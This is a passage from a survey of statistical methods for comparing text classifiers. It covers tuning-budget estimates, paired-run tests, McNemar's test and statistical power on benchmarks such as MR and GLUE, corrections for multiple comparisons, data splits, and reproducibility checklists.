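In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that an estimate can be right on average and still be unreliable in any one study. They tuned a convolutional network and a simpler linear model 100 times each on the five-label SST task, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 results for each and compared the estimates. The unbiased formula gave the weaker model the higher estimate more often than the original formula did.

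That comparison set the budget equal to the number of tries, so the unbiased estimate was the highest score observed. The result is therefore also evidence against the usual practice of comparing the best score from each search. With 100 tries per model, the formulas gave nearly the same curves, so the choice of formula matters little to researchers who run many more tries than the budget they want to compare.

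### Twenty-nine paired runs

Tuning curves don't show how much a result depends on the particular data split. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data was the largest source of variation, and they recommend making every random choice anew in each run, including the split between training and test texts. Ideally this would include the hyperparameter search, but in their experiments 100 evaluations with a fresh search each time took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for one search followed by 100 reruns.

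The cheaper procedure has a flaw. All the reruns share the same hyperparameters, which may suit one split unusually well, so their errors are correlated. If a single score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k runs is

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k.

The second term does not shrink as k grows. If σ is 1 point and ρ is 0.25, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.51 points, about the same as the average of four independent runs.

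Varying more sources of randomness lowers the correlation between reruns. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, which was the usual practice, 100 reruns were equivalent to at most about two ideal ones. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, 100 reruns were equivalent to between two and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task, with no extra computation.

They also proposed a test of whether method A is better than method B:

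1. Train both methods 29 times, using the same data split for A and B within each pair of runs.
2. Compute the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
3. Redraw the 29 pairs at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recompute the share each time to get a 95% confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

A would have to win about 20 of the 29 pairs. The threshold of 0.75 reflects the size of typical published improvements in the tasks they studied. The number of runs comes from a standard formula for 5% false positives and 5% false negatives,

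N ≥ [(1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 (γ − 0.5))]²,

where γ is the threshold. For 0.75 it gives 29. For 0.6, it gives 181, so reliably detecting a small advantage is too expensive for most neural models.

In simulations, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real improvements. Requiring a fixed lead in the average of 50 runs almost never produced a false winner, but missed about 90% of the improvements. The proposed test produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements.

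The fourth step is lenient, because only the upper end of the interval has to reach 0.75. A method that wins 20 of 29 pairs passes, although its true win rate could be barely above one half. The test also requires control over training, so it cannot compare commercial models such as Jev, for which only the test data can vary.

In recent work, Fregonara and colleagues cited this calculation when they chose 30 paired runs per model, and their experiments took about 8,000 GPU hours. For a linear classifier on word counts, 29 runs take almost no computing time.

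### A one-point lead on MR

A significance test takes less computation, because it uses only the two models' answers on one test set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) sets out a procedure for choosing a suitable test, and an appendix to the guide by Dror and Reichart (2018) recommends tests for the common tasks and measures. According to conference slides by Dror and colleagues, only 63 of 180 experimental papers at the field's main conference in 2017 checked significance, and only 42 named the test they used.

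For accuracy the standard choice is McNemar's test, which ignores every text that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of texts that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c disagreements is like a coin toss. The test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that b and c are whole numbers. With fewer than 25 disagreements, the exact binomial probability is the better choice.

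A one-point accuracy lead on MR's 3,554 test sentences means about 36 more sentences classified correctly. Whether that is statistically significant depends on how often the models disagree.

| Disagreements | Only A right | Only B right | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 93 | 57 | 8.17 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 168 | 132 | 4.08 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 268 | 232 | 2.45 | 0.12 |
| 1,258 | 647 | 611 | 0.97 | 0.32 |

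The smallest lead that passes is 36 sentences with 300 disagreements and 46 sentences, or 1.3 points, with 500. The last row is roughly what two models with 77% accuracy would produce if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 85% of the sentences, as the ImageNet models did on images, they would disagree on about 533, and the one-point lead would not be significant.

A test that treats the two scores as if they came from different texts would miss some real differences. Yeh (2000) found in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* that such tests often understate significance in language tasks. For F1, which is not a simple average over texts, Yeh used a randomisation test, which swaps the two systems' answers on a random selection of texts, recomputes the difference in F1, and repeats this many times. If swapping often produces a difference as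 large as the observed one, the lead may be due to chance.

McNemar's test has become familiar in text classification. For example, *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the corrected formula above to compare news classifiers, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it to compare ways of detecting machine-written reviews, with the exact version for small counts. These two papers do not show how common the practice is.

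The test needs both models' answers to every text, so researchers cannot apply it to accuracies copied from earlier papers. It also compares two trained models rather than two methods. When Reimers and Gurevych applied a significance test to single runs of identical methods, they found a significant difference far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

### Test sets too small for the question

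A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test set was too small. The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually want at least 80%.

Suppose model A is truly one point better than model B on sentences like those in MR. McNemar's test detects the difference about half the time if the models disagree on about 300 of the test sentences, and about a third of the time if they disagree on about 500. To reach 80% power, the true gain would have to be about 1.4 points with 300 disagreements and 1.8 with 500.

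In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) made this calculation for GLUE, whose leaderboard accuracies were already high. They used the test predictions of ten systems to estimate how often two strong models agree. They then compared the smallest gain each test set could detect with 80% power to the average gain in papers claiming a new best result.

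| GLUE task | Test texts | Average claimed gain, in points | Smallest detectable gain, in points | Best accuracy, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 94.5 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0 |
| SST | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 | 91.7 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was too small for the test set to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons had adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant if tested. They advised the field to enlarge MRPC and SST or stop using them to compare models.

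Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With a true gain of one point on MR and 500 disagreements, only leads of about 1.3 points or more are significant, and those leads average about 1.7 points. If researchers publish only significant results, the published gains will be two-thirds too large on average, even if nobody tuned on the test set.

### Ten variants and a record

The calculation above assumes one planned comparison. Suppose instead that a team tests ten variants of a method on MR against the same baseline and reports the best. If all ten are exactly as accurate as the baseline, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is up to 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single planned comparison.

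The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten variants, the p-value must be below 0.005. With 300 disagreements on MR, the required lead rises from 36 sentences to 50 (1.4 points), and with 500 it rises from 46 to 64 (1.8 points). A one-point lead, borderline for a single comparison, is then well short of significance. The correction is stricter than necessary when the variants mostly give the same answers. A team can avoid it by choosing one variant on validation data and running a single test.

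*Signs of Struggle* (2025), on detecting distorted patterns of thinking in text, applies the correction for multiple comparisons to three classifiers. It mentions six pairwise tests but divides the significance threshold by three, which is correct because three classifiers form three pairs. Only one difference was significant (p = 0.0046), and it would still have been significant if the threshold had been divided by six.

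No team can count how many attempts the rest of the field has made. In *Accounting for Multiplicity in Machine Learning Benchmark Performance* (2023), Møllersen and Holsbø point out that the state-of-the-art score is the highest of many, so it overestimates the best method's true accuracy. If ten published methods all had a true accuracy of 77% on MR and made independent errors, the record would be about 78.1%. A new method with a true accuracy of 77.5% would be better than all of them but would probably score below the record, so selecting the highest score can hide a real improvement as well as produce a false one.

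Bouthillier and colleagues suggest that results tables highlight every method within the significance bounds of the best, instead of bolding only the top score. They also warn that with hundreds of contestants, any correction for multiple comparisons becomes so strict that the choice of a single winner is partly arbitrary.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is often recommended for comparing two methods on several datasets. It ranks the differences between the methods across the datasets. With only five datasets, as in the graph-network papers, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, so even a method that wins on all five is not significantly better at the usual 0.05 level. Comparisons on more datasets can use such tests. Reusens, Stevens and colleagues compared 11 types of model on 20 datasets in *Evaluating Text Classification*. A recurrent neural network had the best average rank,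 but it was not significantly better than logistic regression or RoBERTa.

### Fixed or random splits

In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits* (2019), Gorman and Bedrick reran systems that label words by part of speech, each of which had been reported to have the best score on the same standard split of English news. They reproduced the published scores but could not reproduce some of the rankings on random splits. They concluded that researchers should evaluate on random splits. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend the same because testing on several sets can reveal smaller improvements than testing on one.

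Søgaard and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2021) that random splits also give overly optimistic scores, because the test texts resemble the training texts more closely than new data would. They prefer several independently collected test sets or, failing that, deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. A random split of IMDB can make the task easier by putting reviews of the same film in both the training and test sets, which the standard split avoids.

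The two proposals test partly different things. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which texts ended up in the test set, and biased or new test sets show whether it holds for other kinds of text. Under either proposal, published scores can't be used as baselines, so researchers have to rerun the old methods on the new test sets. This is easy for a support vector machine but impossible for a method like MHGAT, whose code is unavailable.

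Van der Goot's *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (2021) proposes a separate tuning set for the choices made within training. Researchers who train neural networks use the validation set both to choose when to stop training and to compare versions of a method, so the scores they compare are already inflated. When they notice this, they may compare versions on the test set instead. Adding a tuning set leaves fewer texts for everything else. For example, halving the 710 validation sentences that Yao and colleagues set aside for MR would leave 355 for comparing versions, and a 77% accuracy on 355 sentences has a standard error of 2.2 points.

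### Checklists

*Show Your Work* includes a checklist on which researchers disclose what they did, without having to run new experiments. It builds on the list that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2018 and made compulsory for submissions in 2019. To see how much researchers already disclosed, Dodge and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from a 2018 language-processing conference.

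| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test split | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing equipment | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Method of searching for hyperparameters | 14% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Number of configurations tried | 10% |
| Range of hyperparameters searched | 8% |

No paper reported every item. Most papers gave the best-performing settings, but few gave the number of configurations tried, which a reader needs to judge how much selecting the best result has inflated a score.

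The main language-processing conferences introduced their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 responses to it in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) and found that papers reported more about hyperparameters and validation scores after it was introduced. Researchers said they would release their code for only 46% of submissions. This figure is self-reported, so it is not directly comparable with the 30% above.

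Reusens and colleagues checked 38 earlier papers on text classification for public code, public data and clear hyperparameters. Seven papers had all three, 17 had two, and 14 had one or none. Their table lists 29 papers with clear hyperparameters, but only eight with code that was still available. Two others had published code, but the links no longer worked.

Checklists usually ask which dataset a paper used, but the name alone is not enough to identify it, as with the Reuters collections. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, recommend that data archives assign a new version number whenever a file changes, and a permanent identifier that papers can cite. The documentation for one dataset they describe, of German bank customers, mixed up the categories of eight variables. Researchers had used the faulty version widely since 1994,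 and a corrected one appeared in 2019. Version numbers would also help readers tell whether results on DengueFilipino used the test set from before or after its repair.

### Rerunning published work

A completed checklist does not guarantee that the code runs. In *A Thorough Reproducibility Study on Sentiment Classification*, Di Nunzio and Minzoni (2023) tried to reproduce a 2020 comparison of BERT and related models on the five-label SST task. The original team had released its notebooks, but they crashed because the code expected two outputs from a model that returned six. The original paper described stopping the training early, but Di Nunzio and Minzoni had to add a procedure for this. The original team also reported that test accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next and followed different patterns on different machines. Di Nunzio and Minzoni cautioned readers to choose the model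 on validation data and only then measure its test accuracy.

Results can differ between machines even when researchers fix every seed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results varied with the graphics processor and the version of the software library PyTorch. Even after they restricted each task to specific hardware and software, they could not make one of their five tasks, an image task, perfectly repeatable. An exact match is therefore a poor criterion for a successful reproduction, and the spread over repeated runs is more useful.

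Reproduced scores rarely match the originals exactly. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz et al., 2021) collected several hundred pairs of original and reproduced scores from across the field, and only about one in seven pairs was identical. ReproNLP, a programme in which teams repeat published studies, has concentrated on human judgements of system output, so it offers little evidence about the accuracy of text classifiers. That evidence still comes mostly from individual researchers who had a reason to check a particular result, such as Schutte with gzip and Bingyu and Arefyev with the IMDB record.
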